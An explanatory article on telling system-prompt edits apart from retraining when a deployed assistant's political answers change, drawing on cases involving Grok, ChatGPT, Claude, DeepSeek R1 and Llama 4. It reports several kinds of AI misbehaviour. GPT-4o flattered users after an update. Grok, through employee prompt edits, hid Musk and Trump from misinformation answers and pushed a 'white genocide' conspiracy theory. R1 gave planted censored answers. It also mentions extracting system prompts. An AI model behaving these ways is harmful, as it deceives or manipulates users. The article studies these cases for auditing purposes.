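# Telling system prompt edits from retraining when a deployed AI assistant's political answers change

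## What determines a deployed assistant's political answers

On 17 June 2025, an X user asked Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025). The New York Times later asked Grok the same question using the instructions xAI had in force on 6 July, and Grok answered that the left was linked to more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

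The language model that writes the answers is one of several components in an AI assistant such as Grok, ChatGPT or Claude. If the political content of the answers changes, the company may have trained the model further, rewritten the hidden instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation, or changed something else, such as the search results that feed into a reply. These changes all look the same to a user. The two Grok answers are not a clean comparison, because the first came from the live bot on X and the second from a reconstruction through xAI's programming interface.

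The political scientist Joan Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, uses "model" for the trained network and "system" for the whole product, which consists of the model plus the instructions, classifiers, filters and infrastructure that a developer builds around it. Most of the confusion about why a chatbot's answers changed comes from failing to distinguish the two.

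### The parts of an assistant

The *weights* are the billions of numbers inside a model. Training sets them, and they stay fixed until the company retrains or replaces the model. Timoneda describes three main stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a vast body of text. It then learns to respond to questions with answers by training on examples of prompts paired with good responses. Finally, people rank several candidate answers to each prompt, and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This last stage is an obvious place for political views to enter, because somebody has to decide what a good answer about abortion looks like, and the people ranking the answers rely partly on rules the company wrote.

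The *system prompt* is text the operator places before the user's message to instruct the model. It is mostly ordinary prose, and an employee can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the prompt in its Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively.

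OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives timings for a system prompt edit and a change of model weights, in an episode unrelated to politics. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the assistant flatter users and encourage their impulses. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because the old weights still existed. Producing new weights takes far more work because each update involves a new round of post-training (the stages after next-word prediction), often with many small adjustments that staff test separately, merge and evaluate again. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year or so since its launch.

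The *serving layers* are everything else between user and model: search, memory, filters, routing between models, and posts that the product inserts into the conversation. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and divided the path from question to answer into nine layers. Besides the weights and the company's instructions, their list includes the user's stored context, the sampling settings (which govern how much chance enters the choice of words) and the processing of the finished text. Some of these can be changed with a setting and others require an engineering project, but a company can change most of them without outsiders knowing.

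Developers reach a model through its *API*, a paid programming interface that lets their software send it questions, normally without the consumer product's system prompt. *Unprompted access* means querying the model through the API, or on one's own machine, with no system prompt added. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* listed "injected prefix prompts" for Grok models on the API among the files that xAI publishes. xAI may therefore be adding text to the questions that researchers send Grok without a system prompt.

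A *snapshot* is a dated, named version of a model that the provider says does not change. (Anthropic has dropped the date from its newer names but makes the same promise.) Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a name stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Each name also has a retirement date, after which nobody outside the provider can repeat a test on that snapshot. Some older Claude models also have a shorter alias that points to the latest snapshot, so a tester who uses the alias can unknowingly compare two sets of weights.

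An *open-weight twin* is a downloadable model with the same or nearly the same weights as one in a company's product. Someone testing the twin controls its prompt completely. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that this was possible with DeepSeek's and Meta's models, although neither company disclosed the prompt on its own hosted service. Testers have less to work with for Grok, because xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub has weights for Grok-1, a much older model than the ones involved in the disputes of 2025.

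Outsiders can usually see when new weights reach the API, because they arrive under a new name. In a consumer app, new weights can arrive with almost no announcement. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. System prompt changes are even harder to track. Of the eight companies in the November 2025 survey, only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. By April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab that did so for its chat products. The xAI repository still existed, but in September 2026 its latest update dated from 18 November 2025, although xAI had released at least one new model, Grok 4.20, in between. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged, but it seems more likely that the public copy is out of date.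 Anthropic's disclosure is also partial. It publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for other chats.

### What an outsider can infer from a shift

An assistant draws each answer from a probability distribution:

P(answer | question, weights, prompt, other layers)

Each reply is a random draw, so the same question can get different answers on the same afternoon, and two single replies (like the pair about political violence) are weak evidence of a change. Someone who asks many questions many times can estimate the distribution of answers in May and again in July. If the positions that the system expresses on the same questions have changed, that measured change is an *opinion shift*. But the measurement doesn't identify which weights, prompt or other layers were in use on either date, so any one of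 them, or several together, could have caused the shift.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit is limited because researchers who cannot intervene on particular layers cannot determine whether a shift in behaviour comes from new weights, revised instructions, other components, or some interaction among these. Timoneda, approaching the question from the political side, similarly argues that developers disclose only part of the process, so an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced the behaviour.

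An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose a set of questions yields a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means answers further to the right, and suppose the serving layers stay put. Between two measurements the company both retrains the model and edits the prompt. The outsider sees the score go from 40 to 63. There are two more combinations, which the company may never have released to anyone:

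| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 52 |
| New weights | 45 | 63 |

The prompt's share of the 23-point change depends on which weights it is measured with. Swapping the prompt adds 12 points with the old weights and 18 with the new ones. Retraining adds 5 points under the old prompt and 11 under the new one. Measured separately from the starting point, the two changes add 12 + 5 = 17 points, six short of the total. Those six points are the interaction, 63 − 52 − 45 + 40 = 6, and they appear only when both changes are in place.

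One can still split the 23 points by averaging over the two orders in which the company could have made the changes. This assigns (12 + 18) / 2 = 15 points to the prompt and (5 + 11) / 2 = 8 to the weights. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It is a reasonable convention, but people often need a different number. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the company restored the old prompt tomorrow needs the 18, because the new weights would stay in place. If the company edited the prompt in May and retrained in June, users saw a jump of 12 points and then one of 11.

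### Why the prompt's effect depends on the weights

The interaction in the made-up numbers also occurs in real assistants, because a system prompt can affect the answer only through the model's weights. The model receives the prompt as text, joined to the user's question, and the weights turn the whole sequence into probabilities for the next word. The effect of an instruction such as "be politically incorrect" therefore depends on what training has taught the model to do with instructions in general, and with that phrase in particular.

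Models learn to follow instructions through training, apparently from few examples. Timoneda cites research in which about 13,000 example pairs, and in another case only 1,000, taught models to follow instructions they had not seen before. How closely models follow instructions also varies between releases. OpenAI warns developers in its API documentation that the same system message "could function differently between versions" of GPT-4o. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page advertises that model for "strict prompt adherence", which is marketing copy rather than a measurement, but suggests that sellers regard adherence as a selling point of a particular model. If a company retrained a model only to follow instructions better, its political answers could still shift because it would follow an old line in the prompt more closely.

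Anthropic (2026) has published something close to a real version of the two-by-two. Its test gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. One of the grades records how often Claude acknowledges other points of view. The company ran the test on the API with no added instructions and on claude.ai, its consumer site, with the system prompt:

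| Acknowledges other points of view | API, no prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |

The consumer setting is associated with a gain of 7.2 points for the older model and 18.8 for the newer, an interaction of 11.6 points. More surprisingly, the newer model scored 4.3 points lower than its predecessor on the API but 7.3 points higher on claude.ai. Someone with only API access would have reported that Claude had become less inclined to mention opposing views, while people using the website saw it become more inclined to.

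The claude.ai prompt may differ between the two models, in which case the right-hand column reflects a change of instructions as well as a change of weights. The website may also have other layers of its own. The test measures how Claude handles both sides of a dispute, not how far left or right its answers are. An interaction between weights and prompt can also arise because one model has less room to improve. On Anthropic's main score for even-handedness, Sonnet 5 rose from 86.2% on the API to 95.7% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 5.5 rose only from 97.9% to 99.0%. Sonnet 5.5's smaller gain is probably weak evidence about how closely it follows the prompt, since a model at 97.9% has almost no room left to improve.

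### The available comparisons

To fill in the missing cells, a tester has to keep one part of the system fixed while changing another. *Prompt replay* means running old system prompts on the same model to compare the answers, as The New York Times did with Grok's prompts in September 2025. *Ablation* means removing or restoring one part of a system, such as a line of the prompt, to see whether the behaviour changes.

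| Comparison | Holds fixed | Lets vary | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product, two dates | Questions | Weights, prompt, serving layers | The cause |
| Prompt replay on one snapshot | Weights | Prompt | The prompt's effect on other weights |
| Two snapshots, same prompt | Prompt | Weights | The effect under other prompts |
| Two snapshots, unprompted access | Absence of a prompt | Weights | Behaviour under the product's prompt |
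| Product and API, same day | Date and, nominally, weights | Prompt and serving layers together | Which of them matters |
| Ablation of one prompt line | Weights, rest of prompt | One line | How lines combine |
| Open-weight twin on one's own machine | Weights, software | Whatever the tester chooses | Whether the product matches the twin |

What an outsider can test depends on which prompts and snapshots are still available. If the old prompt is public but the provider has retired the old snapshot, a tester can't fill in the top row of the invented grid. The tester can still measure the prompt edit's 18-point effect on the new snapshot, but not its 12-point effect on the old one. If the old snapshot survives but the company keeps its prompts secret, the tester can only compare the snapshots without a system prompt. This adds a third column to the grid, where the effect of retraining may resemble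 neither the 5 points under the old prompt nor the 11 under the new one. Anthropic's figures show how much results can differ between columns.

Differences between a product's answers and the API's may have causes other than the system prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the prompt's effect by adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts to their API queries. Across 45 pairings of model and benchmark, the average gap in scores between product and API went from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4, which is no detectable change. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning and included no questionnaire of political opinions. A system prompt could therefore still cause a political shift, but investigators should not assume by default that it did.

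### Why not ask the assistant?

A model can often copy out its system prompt, because the prompt is part of the text it is working from, and people have coaxed genuine prompts out of models. But the model produces such a reply in the same way as any other, so the reply may not match the real prompt. In a July 2025 exchange that Willison posted, Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's Grok 4, would not show its prompt. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and the model answered yes. That answer is very weak evidence that the instructions existed, because the question was leading.

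At other times Grok 4 Heavy recited what looked like its instructions. Willison (2025) pointed out that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search, and that too little of the product's workings was visible for anyone to be sure. A model's account of its own retraining is even weaker evidence, because the weights hold no record of past revisions and the model has nothing to copy from unless the prompt or a search result mentions an update.

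Even employees, who have better access, can blame the wrong component. During the flattery episode of April 2025, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, which seemed to confirm McLaughlin's explanation. Days later, in its full account, OpenAI mainly blamed training, where several changes had combined badly, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both explanations may be partly right, since a trained eagerness to please would likely interact with an instruction to match the user's tone.

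### What depends on the answer

Whether a slant came from the system prompt or from training matters in practice, partly because the two kinds of change involve different people. A single employee can alter a system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, wrote in a post that Willison quotes that an xAI employee had pushed a prompt change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. More people are involved in releasing new weights, which at OpenAI go through automated evaluations, expert testers and trials on a small share of users. These checks don't guarantee a good result, as some of the testers had felt that the April 2025 model was slightly off and OpenAI launched it anyway. A slant that came from the prompt raises questions about access controls and sign-off, while one that came from training raises questions about what the company rewarded and which tests it ran.

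System prompt edits and retraining also differ in how quickly a company can undo them. According to The Decoder, xAI had one set of instructions for Grok in place by 6 July 2025, introduced new ones on 11 July and brought back an earlier prompt on 15 July. A company can restore old weights within a day or so if it has kept them and is willing to lose the update's other improvements. Removing a slant while keeping those improvements requires more training. Weights that the public has already downloaded can't be recalled.

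Retraining can affect users whom a system prompt edit does not reach. Anthropic states that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API, so such an edit does not affect a tool that a school or newspaper builds on Claude. A slant in the weights affects every developer who adopts the new version. In the invented example, restoring the old prompt would bring the app's score back from 63 to 45, but it would not change the answers developers get through the API, which never used either prompt and would still reflect the retraining.

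## 2023 to early 2025: testing models apart from their apps

Researchers could use the API to test OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's instructions, but they still had to pick the right model. In 2023, a widely shared paper reported that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the tests used an older model called Da Vinci instead of the one in ChatGPT. Willison, who linked to their critique in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, also noted a problem with the questions. The model had to choose among four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Narayanan and Kapoor found that an open-ended question was far more likely to get an unbiased answer.

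### Comparing dated snapshots

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. The researchers used the API, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to a low 0.1. In one test, they asked each snapshot 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

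GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March (about 1,470) but only 22.1% in June (333). When asked about America's future standing, for example, the March snapshot answered that the US would become less important in the world. The June snapshot answered that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question in June, but 27% of its answers had changed. Some would have changed by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, so chance probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of the changes.

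These results don't show whether the models moved left or right. The 27% includes changes in either direction. GPT-4's lean in June would be hard to compare with its lean in March, because the 333 questions it still answered may be very different from those it declined.

The comparison points to the weights as the cause. OpenAI offered both snapshots at once, so a tester could query them on the same day with the same questions and settings, and without ChatGPT's instructions. If OpenAI kept the weights behind each name fixed, the main remaining difference between the snapshots is their weights. A provider could still put a filter or hidden text in front of only one snapshot. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had given the June GPT-4 a "stronger safety layer", because the share of 100 sensitive questions it answered directly had fallen from 21% to 5%. That phrase could mean more training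 to refuse or a separate filter. A single new filter in front of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seems unlikely, because GPT-3.5's share of direct answers rose from 2% to 8%.

Even if the weights explain the whole change, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which step of training caused it. GPT-4 might have stopped answering poll questions because OpenAI trained it on examples of avoiding politics, or because the people rating its answers preferred caution in general. The change might also have been a side effect of GPT-4 becoming much worse at following instructions. When told to put its answer in square brackets in a particular form, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The poll questions came with an instruction to pick the best single option, so part of the drop in answers may have had little to do with opinions.

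To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the versions of GPT-4 from before and after each training stage, or would have to repeat the training with one element changed. Outsiders can do something like this with other models. For *The political preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado fine-tuned models on political material, which means he trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. On political tests, RightWingGPT moved to the right and LeftWingGPT moved to the left. A late round of training is therefore enough to shift a model's scores, although OpenAI may not have done this.

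### ChatGPT's move to the right

Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu used the snapshot method to measure left-right leanings directly in "Turning right?" (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2025). They used the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people on an economic axis and a social one. Desmarais (2025) reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that they repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model, but ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* seems to describe 3,000 responses in all. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that they worked in "developer mode" (presumably the API), kept the default randomness and used three accounts in case the answers varied by user.

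Every version scored as libertarian left, but the newer ones were significantly further right on both economic and social questions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that GPT-3.5 moved more than GPT-4. ZME Science describes the shift as statistically significant but not extreme.

The result is unlikely to reflect the tech industry's embrace of President Trump, a connection Gizmodo mentions as tempting, because the newer models came out a year before he won the 2024 election. ZME Science identifies the older version as GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and the newer ones as GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106, and the last four digits are a month and day in 2023.

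The authors offered several possible causes, including new training data, adjusted moderation filters, unplanned effects of training, and learning from users. They couldn't determine which were responsible because OpenAI disclosed neither its training data nor how it set its filters. Hedrih quotes them as saying that the shifts were "not directly linked to changes in training datasets", but it's hard to see how they could have known this without seeing the datasets. A snapshot's weights are fixed, so the models could have learned from users only if OpenAI used their conversations or ratings to train the next snapshot.

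Testers lose much of this control if they use an alias instead of a dated name. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked how much models' answers to election questions changed daily. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly on 2 October 2024, just as the alias switched from OpenAI's May snapshot to its August one. Without dated names, researchers had to infer updates from the answers, as *ChatLog* (2023) did from sudden changes in ChatGPT's test scores.

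The election study also recorded an unexplained jump on 3 September. Several Claude and GPT models changed together, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and none of these models had internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have retrained several models on the same day, so the testers' own questions or software may have caused the jump. A later study, *Changing Tunes*, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right that often coincided with new releases.

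### DeepSeek R1 with and without its app

Questions to a snapshot still pass through the provider's serving layers, but a tester can avoid those layers by downloading the weights and running the model directly. The most informative political case from this period is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before answering. People soon noticed that it refused to discuss the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, researchers could check whether the app was responsible.

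DeepSeek's app has its own filters. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), software on the company's servers monitors questions and answers and interrupts or overwrites replies on sensitive subjects. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's app and four other Chinese services in March 2025. They used 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every query five times. Across the services, they found filters that acted on the question, on the answer and on web searches. Some services generated nearly complete answers that never appeared on the user's screen, so the model must have answered before another part of the product blocked the answer. The tests of DeepSeek's app used V3, the company's general-purpose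 model, so they are evidence about the app's filters and not about R1.

Early reports disagreed about whether DeepSeek's model was still censored when run without the app. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) said that the censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally. A TechCrunch item, reposted as Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, called this a misconception, citing a WIRED investigation that found censorship in both the app and the trained model. A local copy's written-out reasoning included an instruction to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution.

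Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) settled most of this with a much larger test in *R1dacted*. They collected questions on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, taking some from Reddit and Twitter and generating others with GPT-4o. They threw out questions that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count. They then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored.

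R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of these. On the other 97.3% it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in both cases it skipped its usual reasoning. A study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

Naseh and colleagues selected the 10,030 questions because R1 censored them, so the set can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of them on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

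| How testers reached the model | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | V3 with search | 240 queries, by Ablove and colleagues | Filters outside the model |
| API of Groq, a hosting company | A DeepSeek model | Quick check by TechCrunch | Clear censorship |
| Published weights | R1 | 2,880 new questions, by Naseh and colleagues | All questions censored on 66 of 96 topics |
| Published weights | Six smaller models derived from R1 | 10,030 questions that R1 censors, by Naseh and colleagues | 0.15% to 0.30% censored |
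| Microsoft's Azure service | V3 | The same 10,030 questions | 13.4% censored |

None of these studies asked R1 the same set of questions through the app, DeepSeek's own API and the published weights, so comparing the rows can't show how much of the behaviour comes from the app. But in the third row, R1 still gave stock answers and occasional refusals without the app's filters, so that part of the behaviour comes from the weights.

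Some people may have thought that local copies of R1 were uncensored because they had downloaded a smaller model and mistaken it for R1. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, but DeepSeek also released six "distilled" models, made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. This explanation isn't certain, because Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that the largest distilled model did refuse on Taiwan, human rights and several other subjects. They used different questions and counted a topic as refused if the model turned down at least half of the requests about it.

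Naseh and colleagues chose the questions because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would score below R1's 100%. That selection could explain part of the gap between R1 and V3, which scored 13.4%. Because V3 contributed to R1's training, the gap also suggests that DeepSeek's later training made the censorship much stronger.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its downloaded weights clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, but Naseh and colleagues found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's website. They don't give a rate for the website. The extra restrictions could come from a system prompt, a filter or both. For models with unpublished weights, *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the boundary between the weights and outside filtering "empirically opaque".

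### Changing the answers by retraining

In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. This was close to a direct experiment on the weights, because the starting point was public and Perplexity described the training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts about them. It then trained R1 on factual answers that included reasoning. A readme on the model-sharing site Ollama gives an example of what Perplexity wanted to fix. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 did not answer the question and instead recited the One-China principle.

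Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive. Naseh and colleagues independently put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers. This is unusually direct evidence that different training on the same starting weights changed the answers.

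Retraining aimed at one behaviour can alter others, and this retraining may also have made the model less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged the original more factual in 58% and 62.5% of cases, though these judges could be wrong. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

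Naseh and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 stock answers added, the model censored 191 of 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen in training, and it began to censor other sensitive topics too. It scored 81% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 85% for a model trained without the stock answers. About 3% of the examples in one round of training could therefore cause a political change of this size, and someone watching only ordinary benchmarks would probably miss it.

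### Llama 4's suggested system prompt

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 along with a suggested system prompt. The prompt, published in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, tells the model never to lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive, and to avoid phrases that imply moral superiority. It also says "do not refuse political prompts" and that the model can help users express their opinion. Meta presents the prompt as a basic template for developers to adapt, and says a good system prompt can reduce unnecessary refusals and "preachy" language.

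Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, observed that prompts like this sometimes reveal problems that remained after training. If this one does, Llama 4 may have refused political requests more often than Meta wanted. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social issues, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. These figures don't settle the question, because if Meta included the suggested prompt when it measured Llama 4, the prompt could account for some of the improvement.

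Meta's page includes no results comparing answers with and without the political line. The test would be straightforward, since anyone with enough computing power can run both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Asking each model the same questions with and without the line would cover all four combinations of model and prompt, which outsiders can rarely do for a closed model. The results would still apply only to the suggested prompt, not to the undisclosed one in Meta's own assistant.

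### When a downloaded model is a valid stand-in

An open-weight twin is useful evidence about a product only if it behaves as the product's model would under the same instructions. The tester first needs the same checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, and a shared name doesn't guarantee that. Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but Willison noted that the version there was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. A political test of the released Maverick could have given a different result from a test of the version users were voting for. R1's weights would also have been the wrong twin for the DeepSeek app that Ablove and colleagues tested, because the app was running V3.

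The chat template also has to match. This is the set of special markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the reply begin, and the model is trained to respond to them. Meta's page gives role markers for the version of Llama 4 trained to hold conversations, but not for the version that only continues text. If the tester leaves out the markers or puts the system prompt in the wrong place, a political instruction may have less effect than it does in the product.

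Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, so that the model needs less memory, but this can change which political questions it refuses. Rager and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 stored with 16 bits per weight and with 8. The 8-bit copy refused 10 groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none. Perplexity had been serving a quantized copy through its API, where the censorship was stronger than in the version it had evaluated. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A likely explanation is that the retraining had changed many weights by amounts small enough for the rounding to erase.

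Llama 4 presents the same problem. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* says that the company released the larger Maverick model in both 16-bit and 8-bit form and supplies code to shrink weights to 4 bits. Two people who report testing Llama 4 may therefore have used weights at different precisions, or faulty software. When Willison first tried Llama 4 Scout through an outside service, it produced pages of repetitive nonsense. Meta's Ahmed Al-Dahle acknowledged "mixed quality across different services" and expected the fixes to take several days.

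Finally, the sampling settings need to match, and temperature can greatly change the apparent size of an opinion shift. Suppose a model chooses between a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, and *d* is the amount by which it scores the left-leaning answer higher. At temperature *T*, it gives the left-leaning answer with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose retraining moves *d* slightly, from 0.2 to −0.2. The share of left-leaning answers falls from 55% to 45% at a temperature of 1, but from 88% to 12% at 0.1. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 because a low temperature makes results easier to repeat, but it can also make a small shift in a near-tie look like a reversal. Some of the 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions that changed in their study may have been near-ties, and ChatGPT's users would have seen a smaller change if the app ran at a higher temperature.

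## February to May 2025: Grok's prompt is edited without notice, then published

Outsiders could not download Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025, so they couldn't test its weights directly as researchers had tested R1's. When its political answers changed twice that spring, they had to infer the cause from the timing and content of the replies, whatever they could see of the prompt, and what xAI admitted.

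### February: the line about Musk and Trump

xAI was already patching Grok 3 through its prompt in the first week. Users found that the model named Donald Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause. The instruction hid the behaviour but left its cause in place.

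On Sunday 23 February, a user posted another instruction, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and identified it as part of the prompt that returns search results, in a post reproduced by MacRumors (2025). Consistent with this instruction, Grok listed other public figures but left out Musk and Trump when people asked who the biggest misinformation spreader was. AI News' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change* reports that TechCrunch reproduced the omission once, before Trump reappeared in the answers on Sunday morning.

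Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added the line. He also claimed that the employee had come from OpenAI, that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin saw the episode as proof that open prompts work, but The Decoder noted that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was meant to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident.

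The evidence that the prompt caused the February omission is very strong. Users published the wording before xAI commented, the wording explains why those two names in particular disappeared, and xAI confirmed the edit. Retraining is unlikely to have removed two names from one kind of answer and restored them within days.

The line applied to search, so it probably affected the answer by changing which sources the model used. Someone who asked the same question with search turned off might have seen no difference. Reproducing the effect today would require the search results from that weekend as well as the line, because later results soon included many stories about Grok censoring its search results.

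Grok's behavior after the reversal is less clear. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that on Sunday Grok answered a question about the biggest disinformation spreader on X with just "Elon Musk", but was hedging by Monday. On Tuesday, MacRumors found that Grok 3 appeared to mention both men again. The answers could have varied because of chance, small differences in the questions or changing search results.

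By 13 April, Grok had become more consistently cautious. The Decoder found that answers from both Grok 2 and Grok 3 described the biggest spreader of misinformation as hard to identify, even when the writer rephrased the question. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The article suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to output probabilities, but different search results could also explain the change. The matching answers from two models suggest a shared cause, although The Decoder gives no earlier answer from Grok 2 for comparison.

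xAI had no public archive of its prompts in April, so nobody outside the company could check whether the prompt had stayed the same. When someone called for more openness about the other ways of controlling Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

### May: replies about South Africa

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes one reply that didn't mention baseball, although the question was about a baseball pitcher's pay. Other users got similar replies to posts about a picture of a dog and the renaming of HBO Max. When people complained, Grok apologised and went back to "white genocide". The replies stopped within hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*,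 and many were deleted.

Late on Thursday, xAI posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which it said had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompt edits. xAI promised to add checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts on GitHub from then on. It did not name the person responsible or publish the added text.

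| Sign | February | May | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | Noticed over one weekend | Began on one morning | New weights, which can also go live overnight |
| Irrelevant replies | No, two names were missing from relevant answers | Yes | Changes to the model's internal activity, or text inserted by another layer |
| Quick reversal | Within days | Within hours | Switching off another layer, or restoring old weights |
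| Company admission | Confirmed the line | Blamed the prompt but gave no wording | A mistaken or self-serving account |
| Readable text | Users posted the line | Only Grok's own account | A line invented by the model |

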